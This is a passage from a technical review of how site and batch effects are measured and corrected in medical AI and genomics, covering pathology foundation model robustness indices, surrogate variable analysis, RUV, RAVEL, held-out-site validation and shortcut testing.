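| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The averages hide large differences between data sets. On Camelyon, nearly all of Phikon-v2's informative neighbours match on hospital. Chance levels differ too. Camelyon has two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, so random neighbours would give 0.5. The oesophagus data have six classes and three centres, so each patch has 2.5 times as many possible OS neighbours as SO neighbours, and random neighbours would give about 0.29.

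### PathoROB's test of predictions, and attempts at repair

PathoROB also tests classifiers built on each model, extending the earlier experiment by Kömen and colleagues on the two Dutch hospitals. Cramér's V between class and hospital rises from 0 to 1 over a series of training sets, but the test data are now balanced instead of reversed. In one case BIFOLD describes, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

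The benchmark reports the average percentage drop in accuracy from the result at V = 0. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object that a fall from 60% to 50% and one from 95% to 79.2% both count as a drop of about 17%, although in a two-class task the first probe has lost all its above-chance accuracy and the second only about a third. They divide the drop by the accuracy above chance instead. On prostate biopsies from two centres, four models that embed whole slides lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, averaged over the range of V.

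The PathoROB team also tried corrections that leave the model unchanged. These substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, notes that in the team's earlier results, performance still dropped across centres when the team combined stain normalisation of the images with batch correction of the embeddings.

Fine-tuning the model raises the index further. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, raised the average for ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, but they have not disclosed their method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open alternative, which trains a model to give matching embeddings to the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Seven models that started between 0.47 and 0.86 ended between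 0.84 and 0.91. Their accuracy at classifying tissue from its neighbours hardly changed, so they kept the biological signal. However, the developers used the index to decide which version of each model to keep, so the final scores are somewhat inflated.

### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues found that the index uses less data than it appears to. On Camelyon, the standard neighbourhood has 11 patches, and 86–93% of them share both class and hospital with the patch in the middle. The first informative neighbour typically comes at about rank 149, so the index uses only 10–46% of patches, depending on the model.

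Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin or CRoMa, searches outward from each patch until it has the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. If d(SO) and d(OS) are the average distances to them,

margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when biology dominates. If the SO neighbours are 0.2 away on average and the OS neighbours 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Every patch gets a margin, so an auditor can count and identify the patches that fall below zero.

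On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 models, and 13 models had medians above zero. Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the highest median, but 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. The margin and the index can also differ on which signal is stronger. Midnight-12k had an index of 0.48, which indicates a slightly stronger hospital signal, but this was based on a fifth of the patches. Its median margin over all patches was 0.11, which indicates a stronger biological signal.

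The margin adds little for ranking models. On Camelyon, it ranked them in nearly the same order as the index did (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour probe for hospital predicted the margin's ranking almost as well. The margin's benefit is in finding the vulnerable patches within one model, but Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated this use. The margin also depends on the labels. When they replaced "benign or cancer" with six grades of prostate tissue, all four whole-slide models had negative median margins, though the set of biopsies changed as well.

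### From a readable site to a biased prediction

Models with higher margins lost less accuracy in the PathoROB test of predictions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on the three data sets, and the older index did about as well. This is good evidence that the measures capture how easily a classifier could pick up a shortcut, although the experimenters had put the shortcut into the training data themselves.

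These measures are computed without the finished classifier, so they cannot show what it relies on. Bias in a classifier also depends on how balanced its training data are, so a model with a poor index can still support a sound classifier, and one with a good index can support a biased one. On hospitals absent from training, the correlation with the margin fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images. Grisi and colleagues do not offer the margin as a replacement for external validation. Evidence that a model uses the site has to come from its predictions, as when de Jong and colleagues traced classification errors to images from the same centre.

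## Finding technical variation that nobody recorded

All the measures in the last section compare recorded sites. But a recorded site or date is usually only a stand-in for the physical cause of the variation, such as reagent quality or laboratory ozone levels, and those causes can change within one site or day.

The 2010 survey of nine genomic data sets found signs of unrecorded technical variation. In the 1000 Genomes sequencing data, 32% of features were associated with the processing date and 17% with the biological outcome, but 73% were associated with the second principal component, so neither date nor outcome seemed to explain most of that component. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because a component is a weighted sum of the features and is bound to correlate with many of them. Some of the unexplained variation may also be biology that nobody recorded.

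Hidden factors can distort test results even in randomised studies. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, took 20 samples of gene activity, split them at random into two groups of ten, and tested every gene for a difference. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in each of three random splits they clearly were not. With 20 samples, a hidden factor unrelated to the groups will still typically have a correlation of about 0.23 with them, positive or negative. Because every gene is tested on the same split, this chance correlation affects all the genes that respond to the factor.

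### An equation with an unknown term

The main genomic methods for this problem share one equation:

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε

Y is the table of measurements, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature. X holds the labels, and β holds the effect of the label on each feature. W holds the value of each hidden factor for each sample, α holds how strongly each feature responds to each factor, and ε is noise. The equation leaves out the baselines. If W were a recorded site, ordinary regression could estimate everything else. When W is unknown, many combinations of β, W and α fit the data equally well, so a method needs a further assumption to choose between them.

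Suppose a laboratory processes eight samples, four from patients and four from healthy people, and changes to a new reagent lot partway through without recording it. It uses the new lot for three of the patients' samples and one of the healthy samples, so lot and disease have a correlation of 0.5. Feature F reads 2 units higher with the new lot and does not respond to the disease.

| | Patients | Healthy people |
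|---|---|---|
| New lot (unrecorded) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature F | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| F minus its group average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

F averages 1.5 in patients and 0.5 in healthy people, a false difference of 1.

### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, look for W in whatever the label leaves unexplained. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) works as follows:

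1. Estimate the label effect for every feature and subtract it, leaving the residuals R = Y − Xβ̂.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal components, to R. It yields patterns across the samples, and each pattern accounts for some share of the variation in R.
3. Shuffle each feature's residuals among the samples, separately for each feature. This destroys any pattern that the features have in common. Subtract the label effect again, repeat the decomposition and note the shares. After many shuffles, keep only those patterns in R whose share is larger than chance would produce.
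4. For each pattern kept, find the features associated with it and go back to their original values. Decompose those, and choose the pattern that correlates best with the one from the residuals. This is the surrogate variable.
5. Fit the label effects again with the surrogate variables as covariates, giving every feature its own coefficient for each.

The method depends on step 4. The residuals of F are uncorrelated with disease because step 1 removed the correlation. If an analyst used them as the covariate, the estimated disease effect would stay at 1 and the remaining noise would fall to zero, so the false difference would look more certain than before. The original values of F separate the samples by lot, and using them as the covariate reduces the estimate to 0. Leek and Storey tried using the residual patterns directly and found that this sometimes produced more bias than no adjustment.

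Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) was tested on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. The hidden factor affected 300 genes, a third of which also responded to the disease. SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5% of the studies, and its correlation with the true factor averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.5 with disease, SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 94.5% of the studies. The average correlation with the true factor was still 0.94, but the standard deviation rose to 0.22. That is about what would result if the correlation were close to 1 in 19 out of 20 studies and close to 0 in the other one.

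Leek and Storey tested surrogate variable analysis (SVA) on real data from a study of ageing in kidney tissue by hiding the recorded tissue type. The top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. Without adjustment, 422 genes appeared to change with age. Adjusting for the true tissue type raised that to 795, and adjusting for the surrogate raised it to about 550 (the paper gives both 538 and 563). About 96% of the genes found with the surrogate were also on the list of 795. So SVA added few doubtful genes, but it increased the number of genes found by only about a third as much as adjusting for the recorded tissue type did.

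SVA fails when the hidden factor is strongly correlated with the label. If their correlation is *r*, subtracting the label effect leaves a share 1 − *r*² of the factor's variation in the residuals. That is 75% in the example above and only 19% at a correlation of 0.9. If all the patients' samples had got the new lot and all the healthy ones the old lot, F's residuals would all be zero. SVA would find nothing, and the analyst could easily conclude that the data had no batch effect.

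The other danger is that a shared pattern may be biological. In a comparison of 15 breast tumours, each with one of two inherited mutations, SVA found a subgroup within one of the mutation groups, and adjusting for it cut the number of significant genes from 96 to 52. Leek and Storey regarded the lost genes as spurious. They may be right, but an undiscovered subtype of the disease would look the same, and *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists as a disadvantage of SVA that it can remove unknown but important biological differences. It adds that SVA has to be run again from scratch on each new data set, which is awkward for a diagnostic model that receives one patient at a time.

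### Removal of unwanted variation

Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, bring in outside knowledge instead. Some genes should not respond to the condition under study. "Housekeeping" genes, which nearly all cells need, are one candidate, and so are synthetic RNA molecules that a technician adds to every sample. For these negative controls β is zero, so the equation reduces to

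Y_c = Wα_c + ε_c

where the subscript marks the control columns. Their method, RUV-2 (for "remove unwanted variation, 2-step"), first decomposes Y_c to estimate W. It then regresses every feature on the label and the estimated W together. Subtracting Ŵα̂ from Y gives a corrected table.

Suppose the laboratory in the example also measured a control feature C, which reads 1 unit higher with the new lot and is unaffected by the disease. Feature G reads 2 units higher with the new lot and 0.5 higher in disease, and its average is 1.5 higher in patients. Within each group, G rises by 2 whenever C rises by 1. C averages 0.5 higher in patients, and this difference must come from the lot. The lot therefore accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1 of the difference in G, and the remaining 0.5 is the true disease effect.

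If C is instead a poor control that rises by 0.25 in disease, its average is 0.75 higher in patients. The calculation then attributes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 of the difference in G to the lot, and the estimated disease effect falls to zero. Feature F, which is unrelated to the disease, appears to fall by 0.5 in patients. The small disease signal in C causes a large error here because G is more sensitive to the lot than C is.

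If lot and disease coincide completely, neither G nor C varies within a group, so the data cannot show how much more sensitive G is than C. RUV-2 cannot separate the effects of lot and disease either. But C still differs between patients and healthy people, which a sound control should never do, so the auditor gets a warning that SVA does not give.

In its developers' tests, on genes that differ between men's and women's brains, RUV-2 performed at least as well as ComBat and SVA. According to *Removing Unwanted Variation from Microarray Data with Negative Controls*, the main difficulty with RUV-2 is choosing how many hidden factors to include. A later version, RUV-4, is less sensitive to that choice. As in the worked example, it first uses the residuals to estimate how strongly each feature responds to the hidden factors, then uses the controls to estimate how far those factors differ between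 the groups. Gerard and Stephens compared many of these methods in simulations built on real data and found that none gave consistently reliable p-values across data sets.

### Controls that turned out to carry signal

Synthetic RNA's share of sequencing reads can differ between biological groups, even though it is added as a control and does not come from the patient. Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) examined a standard set of 92 synthetic RNA molecules in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*. In 128 sequencing runs of two reference samples, these molecules consistently took a larger share of the reads in the second sample, at every sequencing centre. In a zebrafish experiment, their share was consistently higher in treated fish than in untreated ones. Sequencing measures shares of a total, so a treatment that changes the amount of natural RNA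 can also change the synthetic RNA's share.

Scaling the data directly to the synthetic molecules created a general shift in gene activity between two untreated zebrafish samples, where none should exist. RUV worked much better with the same controls. Scaling assumes that a technical change affects controls and genes by the same amount, while RUV assumes only that the same hidden factors affect both, and estimates each gene's response separately. RUV worked better still with a larger set of controls chosen from the genes themselves, since only 59 of the synthetic molecules were usable.

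Replicates offer another way in. If a laboratory measures one sample twice under different conditions, the label is the same both times, whatever it is. Subtracting one row of Y from the other cancels the label effect:

Y₁ − Y₂ = (W₁ − W₂)α + noise

Decomposing the differences between many replicates of the same samples reveals α, the directions in which technical changes move the data. *Correcting gene expression data* (Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed, 2012) uses this method when the labels are unknown, as they are when a diagnostic model is applied to a new patient.

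Without labels, however, a correction has to remove everything correlated with the hidden factor. If an analyst regresses G on the sound version of C alone and subtracts the result, the difference between patients and healthy people is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The correction has removed a quarter of the disease effect, which is again *r*². According to the same paper, the simple unlabelled method should work well only when the hidden factors and the label are not too correlated.

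### Control regions in brain scans

The most direct transfer to imaging is RAVEL ("removal of artificial voxel effect by linear regression"). It uses cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain and fills its cavities, as the control because the fluid's brightness in an MRI scan should not depend on disease. RAVEL aligns all the scans to a common template, decomposes the brightness of the fluid's voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) to estimate the hidden factors, and regresses all the remaining voxels on those factors. The residuals form the corrected scan. The equation for RAVEL in *Harmonization of Brain Diffusion MRI* matches the one for RUV, with voxels in place of genes.

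The developers tested RAVEL on more than 900 people from a large Alzheimer's study. They used the average brightness of the hippocampus, a region that the disease damages early, to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. After RAVEL, a randomly chosen person with impairment ranked above a randomly chosen healthy person 67% of the time, compared with 63% and 59% for two standard methods that only rescale brightness. This is a real improvement, but the test is weak and does not show how much of the scanner signal was left.

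Eshaghzadeh Torbati, Minhas and colleagues found in *A multi-scanner neuroimaging data harmonization using RAVEL and ComBat* (2021) that RAVEL made brightness values substantially more reproducible across scanners. For measurements of whole brain regions, however, they preferred ComBat alone to RAVEL or to the two combined. The University of Pittsburgh Department of Psychiatry reports that 55% of the Alzheimer's-related regions in the study differed significantly between scanners, and that RAVEL and ComBat reduced that number by 54%. By that count, about a quarter of the regions still differed after correction.

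RAVEL has the same weakness as RUV. If the disease affects the control region, the correction can remove part of the disease effect along with the scanner effect. This is a concern in Alzheimer's disease because the fluid spaces grow as brain tissue shrinks, so a voxel near their edge may contain fluid in one person and tissue in another.

In PET imaging, which tracks a radioactive substance in the body, the choice of control depends on what is being measured. *TRAECR* (Ambekar, Zielinski and Eloyan, 2026), a guide to preparing PET scans for analysis, describes a common method that divides the signal in a region of interest by the signal in a reference region. For scans of amyloid plaques, researchers often use the whole cerebellum as the reference, where plaques are essentially absent even in advanced disease. For scans of tau, another protein involved in Alzheimer's, they prefer only the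 lower part of the cerebellum's grey matter.

### Replicate scans

Imaging researchers also scan the same volunteers on several machines. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers from four machines at two sites. Measurements of how water diffuses through the brain differed markedly between scanners, and correcting them made true biological effects easier to detect. The volumes and thicknesses of brain regions showed no significant scanner effect, and correcting them obscured true effects in some regions. Because correction can help one kind of measurement and obscure effects in another, even with the same people and machines, a replicate study is worth doing before deciding whether to correct.

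Travelling volunteers are expensive, and studies that have already finished usually have none. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* describes a substitute that pairs healthy people from different sites who match on demographic characteristics, then treats each pair almost as one person. In a test on 538 people and six scanners, the correction reduced scanner differences and kept the known pattern of damage from the disease. But two people of the same age and sex still have different brains, so their scans, unlike two scans of one traveller, differ for reasons other than the scanner. If the healthy volunteers at one site are fitter than those at another, for example, the method will treat any resulting difference in their brains as a scanner effect.

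### Clustering a model's errors and explanations

An auditor can also start from the model and look for groups of inputs on which it behaves strangely. Consider again the 1,200 patients from two hospitals and a model that diagnoses purely by hospital, but suppose nobody recorded which hospital each patient came from. Among the healthy people, the model is wrong about the 100 from A and right about the 500 from B. All 600 have the same label, so if their images fall into two visibly different groups that match the wrong and right answers, the auditor has found that something other than the disease drives the predictions.

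Such hidden differences can be large. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition. The model ranked a positive case above a negative one 94% of the time if the patient had a drain, but only 77% of the time for patients without one, who still need a diagnosis.

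Automated searches for groups on which a model does badly miss many of them. In 2022 Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they knew the group. Their method, Domino, which clusters embeddings together with the model's errors, found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that no such group exists. No search for errors can find a shortcut that works on all the available data, because relying on it causes no errors there.

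Clustering a model's explanations can reveal technical variation that nobody recorded. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heat map for each image, showing which pixels contributed most to the model's output, and grouped the maps by similarity. For a model that recognised horses, one group of maps concentrated on a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the picture as a horse. The method suits marks that occupy a particular place. Differences in staining or scanner colour balance affect every pixel, and it isn't obvious how a heat map would show them.

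### Dataset-identification tests

The simplest way to look for an unknown difference between two collections is to train a classifier to tell them apart. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained one to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. In 2024 Liu and He repeated this with a modern network and three very large collections whose makers had aimed for variety. The network was right 84.7% of the time on new images, against 33% by chance.

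The test also works without any record of origin, as long as the samples have some order. An auditor can train a classifier to distinguish the first half of the file numbers from the second half, separately for each diagnosis. If the classifier is right for 60% of 400 test patients, its accuracy is four standard errors above chance, and something changed during the collection. Efron suspected that the prostate study's methods drifted as it enrolled its men, and this test could detect that kind of problem. The result does not identify the cause, which may be a new scanner or a change in who came to the clinic.

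### Why embeddings are harder

Biologists know the functions of thousands of genes and can use them to argue that a disease should not affect certain genes, but nobody can make that argument about the coordinates of an embedding. If an analyst rotated all the embeddings in a data set, every coordinate would change, yet a linear probe trained on the rotated embeddings would predict just as well. A "control coordinate" therefore has no stable meaning. Choosing coordinates that show no average difference between diagnoses does not help much, because several of them together may still carry a real disease signal.

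SVA uses a significance test to check whether features share more variation than chance would produce. In an embedding they nearly always do, so patterns for gland, fat and muscle would pass the test along with any pattern for the scanner. The auditor has to compare the images that score highest and lowest on each pattern and judge how they differ, which is slow and sometimes impossible.

The control can be an input, such as a patch of empty glass from each slide, instead of a coordinate. But a scanner may shift the embeddings of empty glass and tissue in different directions, in which case even RUV's weaker assumption fails.

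Replicates transfer best, because they require no knowledge of what any embedding coordinate means. A laboratory can scan the same 50 slides on two machines, subtract the embeddings and decompose the differences. The result covers only variation introduced after the two copies were separated. Rescanning a slide reveals the effect of the scanner but not of the stain. Staining two neighbouring slices in different laboratories reveals both effects but misses differences in how the hospital preserved the tissue.

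## Testing whether a model's predictions depend on site

A model's predictions may not depend on a site signal, even when the signal is easy to find in the model's embeddings. An auditor can test the model at new hospitals, remove the diseased organ from the image, or change the device or the mix of patients, and see how the predictions change.

Most of the studies below measure accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

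### Held-out-site validation

The auditor trains the model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. The auditor compares the results with the score from a random split of the same patients. Normalisation, feature selection and the decision about when to stop training must not use data from the held-out hospital, or information from the test set will leak into the model.

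Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported an early test in radiology in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on the first two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

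The network did about as well in Indiana as at the two sites it was trained on, where its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. In a test set that pools the two, nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the AUC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank all of those correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. An auditor who has no data from an outside hospital can therefore learn a good deal by comparing the AUC within each site with the pooled AUC.

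In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) worked with tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Many of the hospitals that contributed slides had too few to form their own test set. Cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. Howard and colleagues proposed using three folds, with all slides from the same hospital in the same fold. They used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to assign hospitals to folds so that the labels were spread as evenly as possible.

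They then trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours in six cancers, once with these folds and once with ordinary ones. Keeping each hospital's patients in a single fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. The networks could predict 56 of the features with ordinary folds, but they could no longer predict 20 of those when hospitals were kept whole. The AUC fell little for features that pathologists can see, such as whether a breast tumour is ductal or lobular. For breast cancer patients' genetic ancestry, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance. Hospitals serve areas with different populations, so the networks had probably been predicting ancestry by recognising the hospital.

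More recent results depend heavily on the task. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, tested ten foundation models. All ten separated colorectal tumours from benign tissue almost perfectly, even at held-out centres and on held-out scanners. Scores fell clearly on the harder task of sorting breast tissue into four classes, and they fell more for a new scanner than for a new centre. Most of the loss came from confusing different kinds of epithelium, the tissue in which these cancers begin. Perhaps models gain little from a shortcut when the disease is obvious.

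The study also shows that it is hard to hold a site out completely. One centre had scanned the same slides on two machines, so whenever one set was in the scanner test, Akebli and Della Mea removed the other from training. Some of the breast slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which may have been part of the foundation models' pretraining data. If so, pretraining could have included slides from a hospital that was held out when the classifier was trained.

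### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Hospitals can differ in their patients and labels as well as their machines. Indiana's X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from portable machines, which are used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Software labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Mild cases are harder to detect than severe ones, and inconsistent labels lower any model's score, so accuracy could change between these hospitals even if their scanners were identical.

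A model's performance can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of their institution's patients and 0.67 on a second set collected almost a year later.

A model trained at the new hospital gives a fairer benchmark than the old hospital's score does. The single-hospital models from Zech and colleagues make this comparison possible:

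| | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 |
| Trained at Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 |

The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell by 0.085 when it was tested at NIH, but the local NIH model reached only 0.750 there, so the imported model was just 0.033 behind. The NIH model's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but that left it 0.107 behind the local model. The raw drop therefore overstated the problem for the Mount Sinai model and understated it for the NIH model. Comparing an imported model with the local one allows for how difficult each hospital's cases are, although the gap still combines the effects of shortcuts, unfamiliar images and different labelling rules.

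Most of the site signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas is probably technical. Howard and colleagues could identify the hospital from slides with an average AUC of at least 0.964 in every cancer, but the average was only 0.623 when they used the patients' clinical characteristics. These results don't show how much of the lost accuracy was due to shortcuts. They point out that keeping a hospital in one fold will also hide a real biological association if it exists only at that hospital.

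A good score at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. In 2020, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so source and diagnosis were fully confounded. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images from publications and websites and about 112,000 negative images from NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

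DeGrave and colleagues then asked what might explain the half that remained. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the beam had passed through the chest. If either was also associated with COVID-19 in Valencia, it could raise the score there without any sign of disease. The detector also used the patient's position in the frame, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

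### Removing the organ from the image

For a diagnostic model, the equivalent of a control gene is an input that does not contain the diseased part, such as a chest X-ray with the lungs blacked out, a patch of empty glass from a tissue slide, or the silence between words in a recording. The auditor trains and tests a new model on these inputs alone. Any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the diseased part.

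For the 1,200 patients from hospitals A and B, a model trained on blacked-out images could reach 83.3% accuracy just by recognising the hospital. The next step is to calculate the AUC within each hospital. If it is 0.5 in both, the hospital explains the whole result. If it is 0.6, something else in the background is associated with the disease, perhaps the machine that one department uses for its sicker patients.

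In 2020 Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which hid most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The networks detected COVID-19 about as well as networks trained on whole images. A similar example from audio uses the Pitt corpus, which contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. In 2024 Yin-Long Liu and colleagues detected the disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. The same methods reached about 80% on other collections, which is typical for this task. Pauses can carry real signs of dementia, so silence is not a perfect negative control. But pauses probably don't reveal more about dementia than speech usually does, so a difference in recording conditions is a more likely explanation.

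A mask that follows the outline of each patient's lungs can spoil the test, because the outline itself may reveal fluid or an enlarged heart. Blacking out the same rectangle in every image is safer, but the rest of the image still shows tubes, bones and body size, some of which are related to the disease.

Retraining a model on background shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the original model used it. Feeding blacked-out images to the original model does not help much, because its training data included nothing like them and its output may be arbitrary. DeGrave and colleagues made smaller edits instead. Technicians mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter or token, and the marker style differed between the COVID-19-positive and negative collections. When the team swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the detector's estimated odds of COVID-19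 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which changed the patient's apparent position, also raised the estimated odds.

If a model does no better than chance on the background, the tissue may still carry a site signal, for example in its contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one such property. The classifiers detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

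### The same tissue on different devices

An auditor who has two images of the same tissue, either from rescanning a slide or from staining neighbouring slices in two laboratories, can run the finished model on both. This comparison removes any difference between patients.

Suppose the model's diagnosis changes for 16 of 200 slides between scanner A and scanner B. If only three diagnoses change when the slides are scanned twice on A, the difference between scanners probably accounts for most of the 16. Accuracy can still be the same on both scanners, because eight new errors and eight corrected ones cancel out. If scanner A supplied most of the diseased patients in training, and the model calls 14 of the 16 slides diseased on A and healthy on B, it is probably treating A's style of image as a sign of disease. An even split would suggest that the model is unstable but doesn't favour either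 diagnosis on A.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, used a variant of this design on 14 diagnoses, all sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) or tumours that resemble them. They scanned slides from eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained at one hospital, on three scanners, made by Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech. For each of seven networks, they trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three classifiers on the same 280 Aperio-scanned slides. The training slides were the same apart from one missing scan, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the scanner.

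Overall, the classifiers did best when trained on Aperio images. Training on images from another scanner noticeably lowered accuracy with four of the networks, but accuracy stayed high with two others, TITAN and UNI-v2. Within each diagnosis, UNI-v2's embeddings still formed separate groups for the three scanners. This is further evidence that a classifier may make little use of a site signal that is clear in the embeddings.

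Chai and colleagues compared different classifiers on one scanner. They did not compare one classifier's predictions for two scans of the same slide, which would test a finished model more directly. Their other images would suit that test well. They cut one tumour of each kind into neighbouring slices, had 30 hospitals stain them, and scanned them on all three machines, producing 1,243 images. They are releasing these images, which they used to plot colours and embeddings. The colours grouped more by scanner than by staining laboratory.

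Simulating a different stain takes less work than restaining slides. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) separated each slide's colours into the contributions of its two dyes, then recombined them using dye colours and strengths measured on other slides. They made four altered versions of slides from 738 people with colorectal cancer, then ran 306 classifiers that detect a specific DNA repair defect on the original and altered slides. Across these versions, the AUC varied by 0.007 for the steadiest classifier and by 0.079 for the least steady. More accurate classifiers tended to be steadier, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so choosing the most accurate classifier would not reliably give a robust one.

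Passing shows only that a model tolerates the change that was tested. For example, simulated staining alters the colours but not the way a hospital preserved the tissue, and rescanning tests only the scanners the auditor included.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, intervene in training instead of changing the image. Their examples concern age and race, but the procedure would be the same for site:

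1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the site from the same internal features that the diagnosis uses.
2. Train many versions. In some, reward features that help to predict the site. In others, penalise them. Vary the strength of the reward or penalty.
3. Measure how well a probe can read the site from each version's features.
4. Measure how much each version's error rates differ between sites, and correlate this with the result of step 3.

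If the error rates become more unequal as site becomes easier to predict from the model's internal representation, the diagnosis probably depends on site. If the error rates stay the same, the model may encode site without using it.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older than the others, and versions that encoded age more strongly had slightly more unequal error rates (a rank correlation of 0.22, ignoring the sign). When the team removed some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

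They also compared versions from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by about 47% after training with the wide gap. This is strong evidence that being able to read an attribute from a model does not show how much the model uses it.

The results of shortcut testing can be less clear-cut than the conclusion drawn from them. A model for skin diseases was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The correlation in shortcut testing was 0.18, which was not significant, and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause of the lower sensitivity. But 0.18 is not much smaller than the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays.

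Shortcut testing can detect a shortcut but does not measure its size. It requires versions of the model that range from encoding almost nothing about the site to encoding it strongly, and enough patients in each group to estimate error rates. Because it tests a training method, it cannot be applied to a finished model that the auditor cannot retrain.

### Tracing errors to images from the same centre

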